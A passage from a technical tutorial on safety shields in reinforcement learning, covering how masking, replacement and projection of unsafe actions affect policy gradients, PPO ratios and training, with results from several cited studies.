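| Executed action, baseline 10 | 1.33 | −3.33 | 2.00 |

A baseline should not change the expected gradient, but it does here because the scores no longer average to zero. "Retreat" runs with probability 2/3, but the policy gives it only 1/3, so the average score is (0, 0.33, −0.33), and each unit of baseline subtracts that vector from the expected estimate.

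With a baseline of 4, the true value of the state, the agent still learns to cross, but nothing lowers the logit of "leap". That action never appears in the data, so the update for its overrides lowers the logit of "retreat" instead. A baseline of 10 is worse, because the logit of "leap" then rises the most. The same thing happens with no baseline if every reward is 10 lower, so that crossing earns −2 and retreating −8. An agent that starts from equal probabilities and follows this expected update ends up proposing "leap" every time, so the shield makes it retreat for −8 when it could have crossed for −2.

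A critic that estimates the value of a state doesn't record actions, so an override can't make it record the wrong one. For a critic that estimates the value of an action, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training on the executed action. The policy update must then look up the value of the action that the shield would execute, not the proposed one. If the critic's estimate for "leap" has stayed at 20 because "leap" never runs, looking it up directly gives a gradient of (−0.67, −2.67, 3.33), which again favours leaping.

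### Masking the softmax

A preemptive shield avoids the mismatch, because the agent samples only from permitted actions. The program replaces the logits of blocked actions with a very large negative number before it applies the softmax. Their probabilities become practically zero, and the others grow in proportion:

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(s)} \ \text{ for permitted } a, \qquad \mu(s) = \sum_{b \text{ permitted}} \pi(b \mid s).$$

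The denominator $\mu$ is the valid mass, the probability that the unmasked policy gives to permitted actions.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gave the first proof that this produces a valid policy gradient. The mask either leaves each logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so $\pi'$ is a differentiable function of the network's parameters and the policy gradient theorem applies to it. The proof covers only $\pi'$, not the unmasked policy $\pi$.

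In state B, the masked policy picks "cross" and "retreat" with probability 1/2 each and earns 5 on average. Its gradient is (1.5, −1.5, 0). The last component is zero, so the agent learns nothing about "leap" in this state. The gradient for the post-posed shield is different because the two agents behave differently, and each gradient is correct for its own agent.

A post-posed shield can also produce the masked policy if it rejects unsafe actions and the agent redraws until the shield accepts one. The accepted actions then follow $\pi'$ exactly, so the program should score them with $\log \pi'$. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) point out that implementations commonly use $\log \pi$ instead, which can lead to a suboptimal policy even if the shield is perfect. They explain that off-policy learning requires the executed policy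 to try every action the learned policy might choose, and a shield blocks some of those actions.

Yang and colleagues' own method scores actions with the shielded policy and adds a loss for unsafe behaviour. They compared it with a rejection shield on three small games, including a version of Pacman and a car race, with five seeds each. Given perfect sensor readings, their method had 25.7 per cent fewer violations and a 4.8 per cent higher return than the rejection shield. The added loss explains part of the improvement, since the full method had 10.8 per cent fewer violations than a version without it. If the program has a list of the permitted actions, the masked softmax provides the corrected gradient, although Yang and colleagues state that a rejection-based shield cannot use it.

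If no action is permitted, $\mu$ is zero and the formula fails. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) switches to a separate default policy in these states. The agent did not choose the default action, so the program should leave that step out of the policy update.

### The probability ratio in PPO

PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy and then updates the policy several times on the same batch. After the first update, the data no longer come from the policy that is learning. PPO corrects for this with a ratio that *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains as an importance weight, a measure of how much more probable the sampled action has become:

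$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}, \qquad \text{objective} = \min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage. The clipping removes the incentive to move the policy far in one round. The range from 0.8 to 1.2 is the default in SB3-Contrib's *Maskable PPO*, an open-source implementation of PPO with masking.

If the agent samples with the mask but the program omits it when recomputing the probability for the numerator, the ratio in state B starts at $\tfrac13 / \tfrac12 = 0.67$ instead of 1. In general, it starts at the valid mass, $\mu(s)$. An update with a positive advantage then goes through at two thirds of its proper strength. When the advantage is negative, the clipped term is the smaller one, and it is a constant with no gradient. The agent learns nothing from "retreat", and the expected gradient is (0.67, −0.33,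 −0.33) instead of (1.5, −1.5, 0). Wherever the valid mass is below 0.8, the agent can learn only from actions with positive advantage.

If the mask is missing from both terms, the error is harder to notice because the ratio still starts at 1. The ratio equals the correct one multiplied by $\mu_{\text{new}}/\mu_{\text{old}}$. If an update raises the valid mass from 10 to 15 per cent without changing the preferences among permitted actions, the agent behaves as before, but PPO computes a ratio of 1.5 for every permitted action in that state and clips the ratio for those with positive advantages.

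The remedy is to store the mask with each step and apply it to both terms of the ratio. *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026), which uses PPO to divide indivisible items fairly, does this because its mask changes after each item is handed out. According to the paper, computing the ratio without the mask would evaluate a different policy from the one that generated the data.

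With a post-posed shield, the buffer should hold the proposed action and its log-probability. A program that overwrites only the action creates another wrong ratio. For example, if the policy gives "leap" a probability of 0.6 and "retreat" 0.1, and the shield replaces "leap" with "retreat", the buffer holds "retreat" with the log-probability of "leap". The ratio then starts at 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, instead of 1.

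Two checks catch most of these errors. Before the first update on a new batch, every ratio should be exactly 1. With a mask, the probabilities that the program uses for the permitted actions should also add up to 1. This second check detects a mask that is missing from both terms.

### When a mismatch helps

Scoring masked samples with the unmasked policy is not always harmful. For a permitted action, $\log \pi = \log \pi' + \log \mu$, so the mismatched gradient is the correct masked gradient plus a term that changes the valid mass:

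$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi\big] = \nabla J' + (J'-b)\,\nabla\log\mu,$$

where $J'$ is the expected reward of the masked policy and $b$ the baseline. If returns are above the baseline, the agent also learns to prefer permitted actions. If they are below it, the agent learns to prefer blocked ones, and the valid mass shrinks.

In *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning*, Hou and colleagues (2023) show that this "naive" gradient is valid for a composite objective that optimises the masked and unmasked policies in parallel. They also propose an off-policy variant that samples from the masked policy but optimises the unmasked one. After experiments in a simplified strategy game, they recommend the off-policy variant for most tasks and the composite objective for more complex ones.

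Doherty, Beghelli and Toni (2026), in *Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Dynamic Routing*, provide the strongest evidence for a deliberate mismatch. They trained a transformer to assign routes and frequencies in optical networks, where often only 1 to 5 per cent of actions are valid. Their ratio compares the unmasked policy with the masked policy that collected the data, so it goes towards zero if the valid mass collapses. They prevent this in three ways:

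- A loss of $-\log \mu$ penalises low valid mass.
- The program reduces the weight of steps where the valid mass is below a target.
- Steps with too few valid actions do not count in the policy update.

On networks of 100 and 143 nodes, the trained agent supported 3 to 4 per cent more traffic than the best hand-written rule. When the researchers switched to standard masking, training did not converge on either network. Removing the reduced weights also made training unstable. The comparison changed only one component, so standard masking may have suffered from settings chosen for the other method. Still, the result shows that a correct gradient does not guarantee successful training. Unlike standard masking, the additional loss trains the network to recognise valid actions.

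### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón tested masking in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game in which the agent's workers harvest resources and carry them to a base. Invalid actions break the game's rules and have no effect, so they waste time but do no damage. Each action has eight components, such as the direction to move, but the mask covered only the unit to command and the target to attack. A random choice of unit is valid 12.5 per cent of the time on a 4×4 map but only 0.35 per cent on a 24×24 map.

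The researchers trained agents with PPO for 500,000 steps, using four seeds per setting. They compared masking against four penalties for invalid actions (0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1) and against naive masking, which samples from the masked policy but computes the gradient from the unmasked one. They also tested agents trained with a mask after removing it. A return of 40 counted as solving the task.

| Map | Return, best penalty | Return, masking | Return, naive masking | Return, mask removed | Training needed, masking | Training needed, naive masking |
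|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 | 9% | 12% |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 11% | 14% |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 11% | 31% |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 17.4 | 18% | 49% |

Penalties worked on the smallest map and failed on all the others. On the larger maps, agents with a penalty of 0.01 almost never chose an invalid unit, but they hardly harvested anything. They had learned to avoid the penalty without finding the reward. Override penalties can cause this kind of over-caution, and in this task random exploration almost always triggered the penalty.

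Naive masking did better than one might expect, and on the smallest map its agents learned to cross to the far side for more resources. But it slowed down much more than correct masking as maps grew, and its policy changed far more between updates. Huang and Ontañón measured these policy changes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how much two probability distributions differ, and warn that such large changes may hurt performance on harder tasks.

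### How unmasked training suppresses valid actions

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason training goes so badly without masking. In a dungeon game, for example, "descend" might work only on a staircase. Before the agent finds a staircase, every attempt to descend fails, and each update lowers the probability of "descend" in the states the agent has visited. The policy uses the same network parameters at the staircase, so the probability falls there too. When the agent reaches a staircase, it hardly ever tries to descend.

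Their theorem assumes that the logits are linear in a vector of features $\phi(s)$, as in the last layer of a neural network. It concerns an action $a$ that is invalid in all visited states but valid in an unvisited state $s^*$, and it has two conditions. In visited states, $a$ must be worse than the best valid action by some margin. The features of $s^*$ must also overlap with those of the visited states, in the sense that

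$$\kappa_\tau = \eta\;\phi(s^*)^{\top}\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[\,\pi_\tau(a \mid s)\,\lvert A_\tau(s,a)\rvert\,\phi(s)\,\big] > 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A_\tau(s,a)$ the advantage at update $\tau$. Each update then lowers the logit of $a$ in $s^*$ by $\kappa_\tau$. Logit changes add up to zero across actions, so the denominator of the softmax cannot fall below its starting level. If all $n$ actions start out equally likely, it follows that after $T$ updates

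$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}, \qquad K_T = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} \kappa_\tau.$$

Zabounidis and colleagues describe this as exponential suppression, but the bound is exponential in $K_T$, not necessarily in the number of updates. Each $\kappa_\tau$ is proportional to the probability of $a$ in visited states, so the suppression slows as the agent tries $a$ less often.

An entropy bonus, a common addition to PPO that rewards the policy for staying random, keeps the probability from falling below $\exp\big(-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma))\big)$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the bonus and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. This bound offers little protection in practice. With $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the settings for two of the paper's three network types, and a largest reward of 1, the bound is $e^{-10{,}000}$.

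The experiments confirm that suppression happens in deep networks. Craftax is a survival game with 43 actions, of which 5 to 8 are typically valid. The action "descend" started with a probability of 0.023. Without a mask, its probability on staircases fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

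The effect on final performance was smaller. After a billion steps, masked agents earned 4 to 13 per cent more than unmasked ones in Craftax. In a simpler version of the game, the difference was at most 3 per cent, and unmasked agents earned more with one type of network. Suppression therefore mainly delayed learning in these games, although an agent with less training time might never recover.

The same mechanism can affect a post-posed shield. If the shield replaces a proposed action with a poor fallback or adds a penalty, the agent learns to avoid proposing that action, and the network may generalize this avoidance to states where the action is safe. For example, if the shield often stops a robot from turning left beside a wall, the robot may become less likely to turn left in the open. If the fallback is the best safe action and there is no penalty, the blocked proposal is no worse than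 any other, and the theorem's first condition fails.

### What the network knows without its mask

Masking prevents suppression by sending no gradient to blocked actions, so the network does not learn to avoid them either. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) notes that updates therefore push down valid actions with poor results more than invalid ones. In state B, where "leap" is blocked, masked training raises the logit of "cross", lowers that of "retreat" by the same amount and leaves that of "leap" unchanged. If all three start at 0, the masked policy crosses on 98 per cent of visits once the logits reach 2, −2 and 0. Without the mask, the same network proposes "leap" on 12 per cent of visits, seven times as often as "retreat". An agent trained behind a post-posed shield that substitutes "retreat" would propose "leap" on only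 about 1 per cent of visits by the time it also crosses on 98 per cent.

In the μRTS experiments, removing the mask reduced the return only slightly on the smallest map but by more than half on the two largest. Without it, the agents on the 16×16 map chose an invalid unit about 165 times in a game of at most 200 steps. They still earned far higher returns than agents trained with penalties, so they had learned useful behaviour but relied on the mask to pick the unit.

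In Craftax, the same dependence appears inside the network. Agents trained with a mask gave "descend" a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was invalid. The network's features for states with and without a staircase had a correlation of about 0.8, so it barely distinguished them. Switching the mask off and continuing to train is also risky, because strongly overlapping features make suppression spread.

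Zabounidis and colleagues propose training the network with the mask on while also teaching it to predict which actions are valid. At test time, these predictions can replace the true mask. Training the classifier puts more weight on errors that would change the policy most. The table shows returns in Craftax.

| Network | No mask in training or test | True mask in both | Mask and classifier in training, true mask in test | Mask and classifier in training, predicted mask in test |
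|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 26.9 | 30.4 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Transformer hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

With predicted masks, the agents did about as well as agents that had never had a mask. The paper also reports that agents trained with a mask but no classifier collapsed to a return of −0.9 under predicted masks. This result is weak evidence about the effect of dropping the mask, because the predictions came from an untrained part of the network. Running these agents with no mask would have tested that directly.

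The classifier was right about 99 per cent of the time, but the weighting of its loss also mattered. With a standard loss that ignores the policy, the hybrid network's return was only 21.2 using predicted masks. In Craftax, wrongly permitting an invalid action usually wastes one move. If the mask is a safety shield, the same error can permit an unsafe action, so a learned mask does not keep the shield's guarantee.

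## Handle continuous actions by replacing, projecting or masking

A steering angle or a motor's thrust can take infinitely many values, so a shield for continuous actions works with a region of safe actions instead of a list. It can keep the executed action inside that region in three ways. Replacement swaps an unsafe proposed action for a safe one that need not resemble it. Projection moves the proposed action to the closest safe action. Masking rescales the agent's output range so that every output corresponds to a safe action.

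Suppose an agent can propose any number from −2.5 to 2, and the actions from −1 to 0.5 are safe in the current state. The reward is $-(e-0.2)^2$, where $e$ is the executed action, so the best action is 0.2. The agent draws its proposals from a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so about half of them are above the safe range.

| Method | Proposal of 0.6 becomes | Proposal of 2 becomes | Executed actions |
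|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed replacement by 0 | 0 | 0 | half are exactly 0 |
| Random replacement | any safe action | any safe action | half are spread evenly from −1 to 0.5 |
| Projection | 0.5 | 0.5 | half are exactly 0.5 |
| Masking | 0.03 | 0.5 | a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.17 |

A fixed replacement usually comes from a failsafe controller, such as one that brakes. It needs only one safe action, so it still works when there is no time to calculate the whole safe region. Random replacement samples uniformly from the safe region, which makes the agent explore more widely than its policy would. In the example, about 32 per cent of executed actions fall in the lower half of the safe range, compared with 7 per cent of proposed actions.

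Projection solves an optimisation problem at every step, and engineers usually write its safety condition in one of two forms. A control barrier function limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe states. Model predictive control looks for a sequence of actions that ends in states known to be safe.

In its simplest form, masking stretches or shrinks one interval to fit another:

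$$e = e_{\min} + (a - a_{\min})\,\frac{e_{\max}-e_{\min}}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}.$$

The learning tuple must then contain the agent's output $a$, because the mask changes almost every action. For example, if the agent outputs 0.5, the mask changes it to 0 before it is executed. If the program records 0 and the result is good, the agent learns to output 0, which the mask changes to −0.17.

### The benchmark of 2022

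Krasowski and colleagues published the first experimental comparison of all three methods in 2022 and revised it in 2023. They used two balancing tasks, keeping a motor-driven pendulum upright and hovering a quadrotor at a fixed point despite random disturbances. All three methods kept the system inside the same robust control invariant set, a set of states that a controller can always keep the system in as long as the disturbances stay within known bounds.

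The researchers trained TD3, SAC and PPO with continuous actions, and PPO and deep Q-learning with discrete ones. Training lasted 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. No shielded agent ever left the safe set. On the quadrotor, the unshielded versions of TD3, SAC and continuous PPO had violation rates of 94 to 96 per cent in tests after training, and average rewards between −0.86 and −0.90.

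The next table gives the average reward of the shielded quadrotor agents in the same tests, with the override rate in brackets. These agents learned from their proposed actions without a penalty. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 |
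| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.16 |
| Deep Q-learning | −0.05 (0%) | −0.09 (12%) | −0.15 |

With SAC, random replacement earned −0.15 with a 5 per cent override rate, while projection earned −0.20 with a 52 per cent override rate. Replacement was the best method on average, as Krasowski and colleagues concluded, but projection did better with continuous PPO and masking did better with TD3. The PPO results had standard deviations of up to 0.16, so only the larger gaps are informative.

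The benchmark also compared the four learning tuples. The next table averages the quadrotor test results over all five algorithms.

| What the agent learns from | Random replacement | Failsafe replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.18 | −0.23 | −0.24 |
| Proposed action with penalty | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.21 |
| Executed action | −0.25 | not tested | −0.27 |
| Both, with penalty | −0.24 | not tested | −0.24 |

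A constant penalty improved the average for every method. The table has two gaps because the failsafe controller may return an action that is not in the discrete agents' list.

Recording the executed action helped projection on average during training, but in testing the effect depended on the algorithm. With projection, it improved the reward of all three off-policy algorithms (TD3 from −0.25 to −0.21, deep Q-learning from −0.09 to −0.06, and SAC from −0.20 to −0.19), while both versions of PPO fell to −0.44. The pendulum task was too easy to separate most configurations, and nearly all of them scored between −0.06 and −0.15. The clear exceptions were again the PPO agents that learned from projected actions, which scored −1.14 with continuous actions and −0.52 with discrete ones. This error is expected when an on-policy algorithm evaluates an action that its policy did not choose.

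Krasowski and colleagues saw two practical problems with projection. An action on the edge of the safe region often leads to a state with a smaller safe region, so a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave the agent with almost no safe actions to choose from. Small numerical errors can also make the optimisation problem unsolvable, and the shield then needs a backup action.

Random replacement may have a further advantage because it works like a built-in penalty for unsafe proposals. In the one-dimensional example, projection gives every proposal above 0.5 a reward of −0.09, the same as proposing 0.5 itself, while random replacement gives those proposals −0.39 on average. This penalty could explain why random replacement had lower override rates than projection with all five algorithms. For the same reason, the result may not carry over to tasks where taking a random safe action badly hurts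 performance. The survey in the same paper describes a study of energy systems in which a failsafe controller did better than random replacement.

The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. In both tasks, staying near the balance point is safe and rewarding, so the best policy rarely needs to go near the limits. Its masking method was also the first of its kind for continuous actions. It required the safe region to be a box with the same centre as the full action range, so when the true safe region had another shape, the mask had to leave out some safe actions.

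### Masks that fit the safe region

In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) removed the restriction to boxes by developing three masks for convex regions, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. This matters for a quadrotor, where the safe thrust of one rotor depends on the thrust of the other.

The ray mask draws a line from the centre $c$ of the safe region through the agent's output $a$. It then shrinks the distance from the centre in the same proportion as the safe region is smaller than the full range in that direction:

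$$e = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{full}}(a)}\,(a-c),$$

where the two $\lambda$ are the distances from the centre to the edge of each region. In the one-dimensional example they are 0.75 and 2.25, so the mask divides every distance by three. Different outputs always lead to different executed actions. The rescaling does not depend on the policy's parameters, so the correct policy gradient simply uses $\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$ for the original output.

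The generator mask is for zonotopes, shapes built from a centre and a set of line segments. The agent outputs one number between −1 and 1 for each segment, and the mask computes $e = c + G\beta$, where $c$ is the centre, $\beta$ holds those numbers and the columns of $G$ are the segments. If there are more segments than action dimensions, several outputs can lead to the same action, so the program has to score the executed action under the transformed bell curve, with mean $G\mu + c$ and covariance $G\Sigma G^{\top}$.

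The distributional mask sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and scales up the rest, like a masked softmax. Sampling an action requires a random walk through the safe region at every step. The correct gradient includes a term for the total probability of safe actions, but Stolz and colleagues left it out because they could not compute it for zonotopes. Leaving it out creates the same mismatch as scoring masked discrete actions with the unmasked policy. In the one-dimensional example, the scores of the sampled actions average −1.6 instead of zero, so the expected gradient again depends on the baseline.

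Stolz and colleagues tested the masks with PPO on a navigation task, two quadrotor tasks and a simulated walking robot, after 50 tuning trials for each method and task. With any of the three masks, PPO learned faster and reached higher final rewards than it did without one. The ray and generator masks did best. The distributional mask took longer to run and did worse, possibly in part because of the missing gradient term. These results make masking a stronger option than it appeared in 2022, at least for PPO and when a program can compute the region's centre and edges.

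### Where to put the projection

Projection remains common because many engineers already have a control barrier function or a predictive controller. Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to connect the projection to the learning algorithm. If the projection is part of the environment, the agent learns the value of the actions it proposes, without any information about the shield. If the projection is part of the policy, the critic learns the value of the executed actions, and the policy update differentiates through the projection.

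Both versions have the same optimal values. In each, the agent proposes an action, the projection turns it into a safe one, and the environment responds. The versions differ only in whether the projection counts as part of the agent or part of the environment. Any safe policy is available in both, because the agent can always propose the safe action itself, so neither version can have a higher best return.

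For some algorithms, even the updates are identical. A2C computes advantages from only rewards and state values, so the action the program records affects neither the advantage nor the critic's update. Markgraf and colleagues prove that two such agents with the same starting parameters stay identical throughout training, provided the policy update uses the proposed action. Their analysis does not cover PPO, but PPO normally uses the same kind of critic and advantage, so the argument should extend to it if the probability ratio also uses the proposed action.

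The condition on scoring comes from Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*. A projected bell curve has no ordinary probability density, because it puts a lump of probability exactly on the limit. Gros and colleagues showed that the gradient is still unbiased if the program combines the advantage of the executed action with the score of the proposal:

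$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,A(s,e)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\,\big].$$

Scoring the executed action can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose the bell curve has moved to a mean of 1. The proposals above 0.5 have an average score of 0.58 with respect to the mean, but the executed action 0.5 has a score of −2. These proposals earn slightly less than the safe ones, so their update should lower the mean, but scoring the executed action instead raises it.

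Gros and colleagues also found that projection can reduce the reward a Q-learning agent earns. A critic that learns only from executed actions may overrate an unsafe one, and the safe action closest to it may not be the best safe action. Their remedy is the restricted maximum already described for discrete actions, except that the agent searches a continuous safe region instead of a list of safe actions.

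### Why the gradient disappears

Action aliasing is a bigger problem for deterministic algorithms such as TD3, which improve their actions by following the slope of the critic. The shield changes proposals of 0.6 and 2 to 0.5, and both get a reward of −0.09, so an agent that proposes 2 has no slope to follow towards the best action, 0.2.

If the projection is part of the environment, the problem appears in the critic. A perfect critic gives the same value to all proposals that lead to the same executed action, so with one action dimension it is flat beyond the limit. With two action dimensions and a straight edge, it is flat along any line that extends outward from the edge at a right angle. At a corner of the safe region, it is flat across a wedge of proposals, because they all lead to the same action.

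If the projection is part of the policy, the critic only has to evaluate safe actions, and the problem moves to the Jacobian $M$, the matrix of derivatives of the executed action with respect to the proposal. Gros and colleagues derived the correct gradient for this case:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\nabla \pi(s)\; M(s)\; \nabla_e Q(s,e)\,\big].$$

In one dimension, $M$ is 1 inside the safe range and 0 outside it. In two dimensions with the limit $e_1 \le 0.5$, an unsafe proposal gives

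$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The agent can still learn how to change its second action component, but it learns nothing about the first. The matrix is rank-deficient, so it removes at least one direction, and at a corner it can remove every direction.

With perfect critics, the two versions compute the same gradient, since the chain rule turns one formula into the other. In practice, the critic is a neural network that never becomes exactly flat, and its remaining slope may happen to point the right way. The zeros in the Jacobian, however, are exact however good the critic is. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected the projection to harm deterministic agents more when it is part of the policy.

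They illustrated both problems for a single state of a quadrotor. Without a shield, the agent reached the best action, which was safe, after 50 policy updates. With the projection in the environment, it ended up proposing an unsafe action whose projection was not the best safe action. With the projection in the policy, it also failed to reach the best action.

Random policies can still learn something, because a few of their proposals may land in the safe range and earn a different reward. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean of 1, about one proposal in six does so. With a mean of 2, only about one in 740 does, and the agent again learns almost nothing.

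### Remedies for action aliasing

A squared-distance penalty restores the missing slope. With a weight of 1, the penalty for proposals above the limit is $(a-0.5)^2$, and its slope is $2(a-0.5)$. The slope is 0.2 for a proposal of 0.6 and 3 for a proposal of 2, so training lowers both towards the limit and lowers the larger one faster.

The penalty only moves proposals as far as the limit. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update removes a fifth of the remaining excess, so the excess never quite reaches zero. In practice, noise or a critic that smooths out the bend at 0.5 can push the proposal below 0.5. The slope of the task reward then moves it to 0.2.

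If the projection is part of the environment, the program can subtract the penalty from the reward. This does not work if the projection is part of the policy, because the Jacobian removes the same direction from the gradient whatever the critic has learned. Markgraf and colleagues compare two alternatives that bypass the Jacobian:

- The first adds the squared distance directly to the policy's loss. It considers only the current step, so it can push a proposal to the edge of the safe region but no further.
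- The second trains an additional critic to predict the discounted sum of future penalties for a proposal. This penalty critic can also steer the agent away from safe actions that would lead to overrides later, so it can move proposals into the interior of the region.

The researchers tested these methods on the four tasks from their study of penalty weights. The table shows average test returns for TD3, using the best of four weights for each method with a penalty or additional loss. The last column shows how much longer training took when the projection was part of the policy, without either remedy.

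| Task | In environment, no penalty | In environment, penalty | In policy, no remedy | In policy, distance loss | In policy, penalty critic | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 | 6.0× |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 | 12.0× |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 | 12.3× |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 | 3.6× |

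Without remedies, putting the projection in the policy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, where some training runs failed to converge. This supports the prediction about the Jacobian. With a remedy, projecting in the policy gave the best return on every task except the quadrotor, where a simple reward penalty in the environment did slightly better. The penalty critic did better where safe actions also tended to be good ones. The distance loss was enough in the navigation task, where the best safe action usually lies on the edge of the safe region.

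The comparison somewhat favours the remedies, because the best of four weights was chosen by test return, which partly reflects luck. Many returns had standard deviations between 6 and 20. Agents using the remedies also still triggered many overrides. The best quadrotor agent with a penalty critic triggered 135 per episode, compared with 46 for the best agent with a reward penalty.

As the theory predicts, A2C without a remedy produced identical results in both versions. On the pendulum, a distance loss on the mean of its bell curve raised its average return from −177 to between −8.0 and −7.1 at every weight tested, while the best reward penalty raised it to −24.6. On the quadrotor, the reward penalty did better than the distance loss, with −50.3 against −58.6. In the navigation task, every remedy made A2C worse.

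The distance loss also takes little compute. For a convex safe region, the gradient of the squared distance is twice the correction, $2(a-e)$. The shield has already computed $e$, so the program does not need to differentiate through the projection.

### Differentiable shields

Most of the additional training time in these experiments came from differentiating through a general-purpose optimisation program. Markgraf and colleagues expect newer methods to reduce this time. One way to avoid it is to make the projection simple enough to solve with a formula. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) does this for a simulated four-legged robot.

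They train a group of neural networks to predict whether the robot will stay upright over the next steps. The shield turns this prediction into one linear condition on the action, $g^{\top}e \ge c$, and makes the smallest correction that satisfies it, with some slack where the networks disagree:

$$e = a + \frac{\max(c - g^{\top}a,\,0)}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda}\;g.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the disagreement between the networks, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the condition stricter. If $\sigma$ is zero, this is an ordinary projection with a rank-deficient Jacobian. A positive $\sigma$ adds slack, which restores the missing direction but lets the action exceed the limit. In the one-dimensional example, with $\sigma^2/\lambda = 0.25$, the shield changes a proposed action of 2 to 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the derivative is 0.2 instead of 0. The learned networks and the linear approximation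 add further errors, so this shield reduces failures but doesn't rule them out.

The agent learns with PPO and an "anticipation loss", the squared distance between the policy's mean and the filtered action. Ju and colleagues tested it on flat and uneven ground with noisy actions and sudden pushes. Standard PPO failed quickly as the noise became more frequent. Their method had the highest success rates and did better than PPO with a learned shield that predicts only one step ahead. Predicting 25 steps (half a second) ahead worked best, while predicting 50 steps ahead made the shield too cautious.

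The experiments provide little evidence that differentiability itself helps, because the two shields also differ in how far they look ahead, and the ablation varies only that horizon. The shield's derivative matters only for the anticipation loss, since PPO's main update doesn't need it.

### Which method to use

For PPO and A2C, the simplest sound choice is to treat the shield as part of the environment and store the proposed action with its log-probability. Differentiating through the shield has no benefit in the policy-gradient update. If the policy keeps proposing many actions outside the safe region, a distance loss on its mean is an easy first remedy, and a reward penalty is the main alternative. A ray mask avoids aliasing and is worth trying if the safe region is convex and its centre and edges are quick to compute.

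For TD3 and other deterministic algorithms, a projection in the environment is a strong starting point, with a small squared penalty added if the agent gets stuck. Moving the projection into the policy makes sense only with a distance loss or a penalty critic, and only if the better return justifies 4 to 12 times the training time. Training time is less of a concern when the shield has a closed-form solution, because its derivatives take very little compute.

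There is less evidence for SAC. Its critic evaluates actions, so the proof that the two versions are identical does not apply, and the critic can become flat, as in TD3. In the 2022 benchmark, SAC did better with random replacement than with projection, and the choice of learning tuple made almost no difference.

A value-based agent should search the safe region for the highest-valued action instead of projecting its highest-valued action overall onto that region. If the search is too slow, the designer can divide the action range into discrete actions and mask the unsafe ones, though this makes control less precise.

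The shape of the safe region sometimes determines which method to use. If the region is not convex, two safe actions may be equally close to a proposed action, and with projection a tiny change in the proposal can then make the executed action jump from one to the other. If the program can check single actions but cannot describe the region, the practical option is to replace unsafe actions with those of a failsafe controller. Adding a constant penalty is sensible, since it improved the average result of failsafe replacement from −0.23 to −0.19 in the quadrotor benchmark.

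## Read the training curves: exploration and speed

When a shield overrides an action, it can also change every state that follows. The agent then learns from different experience, so its reward curve may rise faster or slower than an unshielded agent's, even if both use the same algorithm.

### Which states the agent visits

Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of steps that an agent with policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ without a shield, and $d_\pi^{\text{sh}}(s)$ the share with the shield on. The total variation distance measures the gap between them:

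$$\text{TV} = \tfrac12 \sum_s \big|\,d_\pi(s) - d_\pi^{\text{sh}}(s)\,\big|.$$

The distance is 0 if the agent visits the same states equally often in both cases, and 1 if it visits entirely different states in each. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses this distance, without the factor ½, for robots that learn from human demonstrations. It compares the states in the demonstrations with those the robot reaches when a safety filter corrects its actions.

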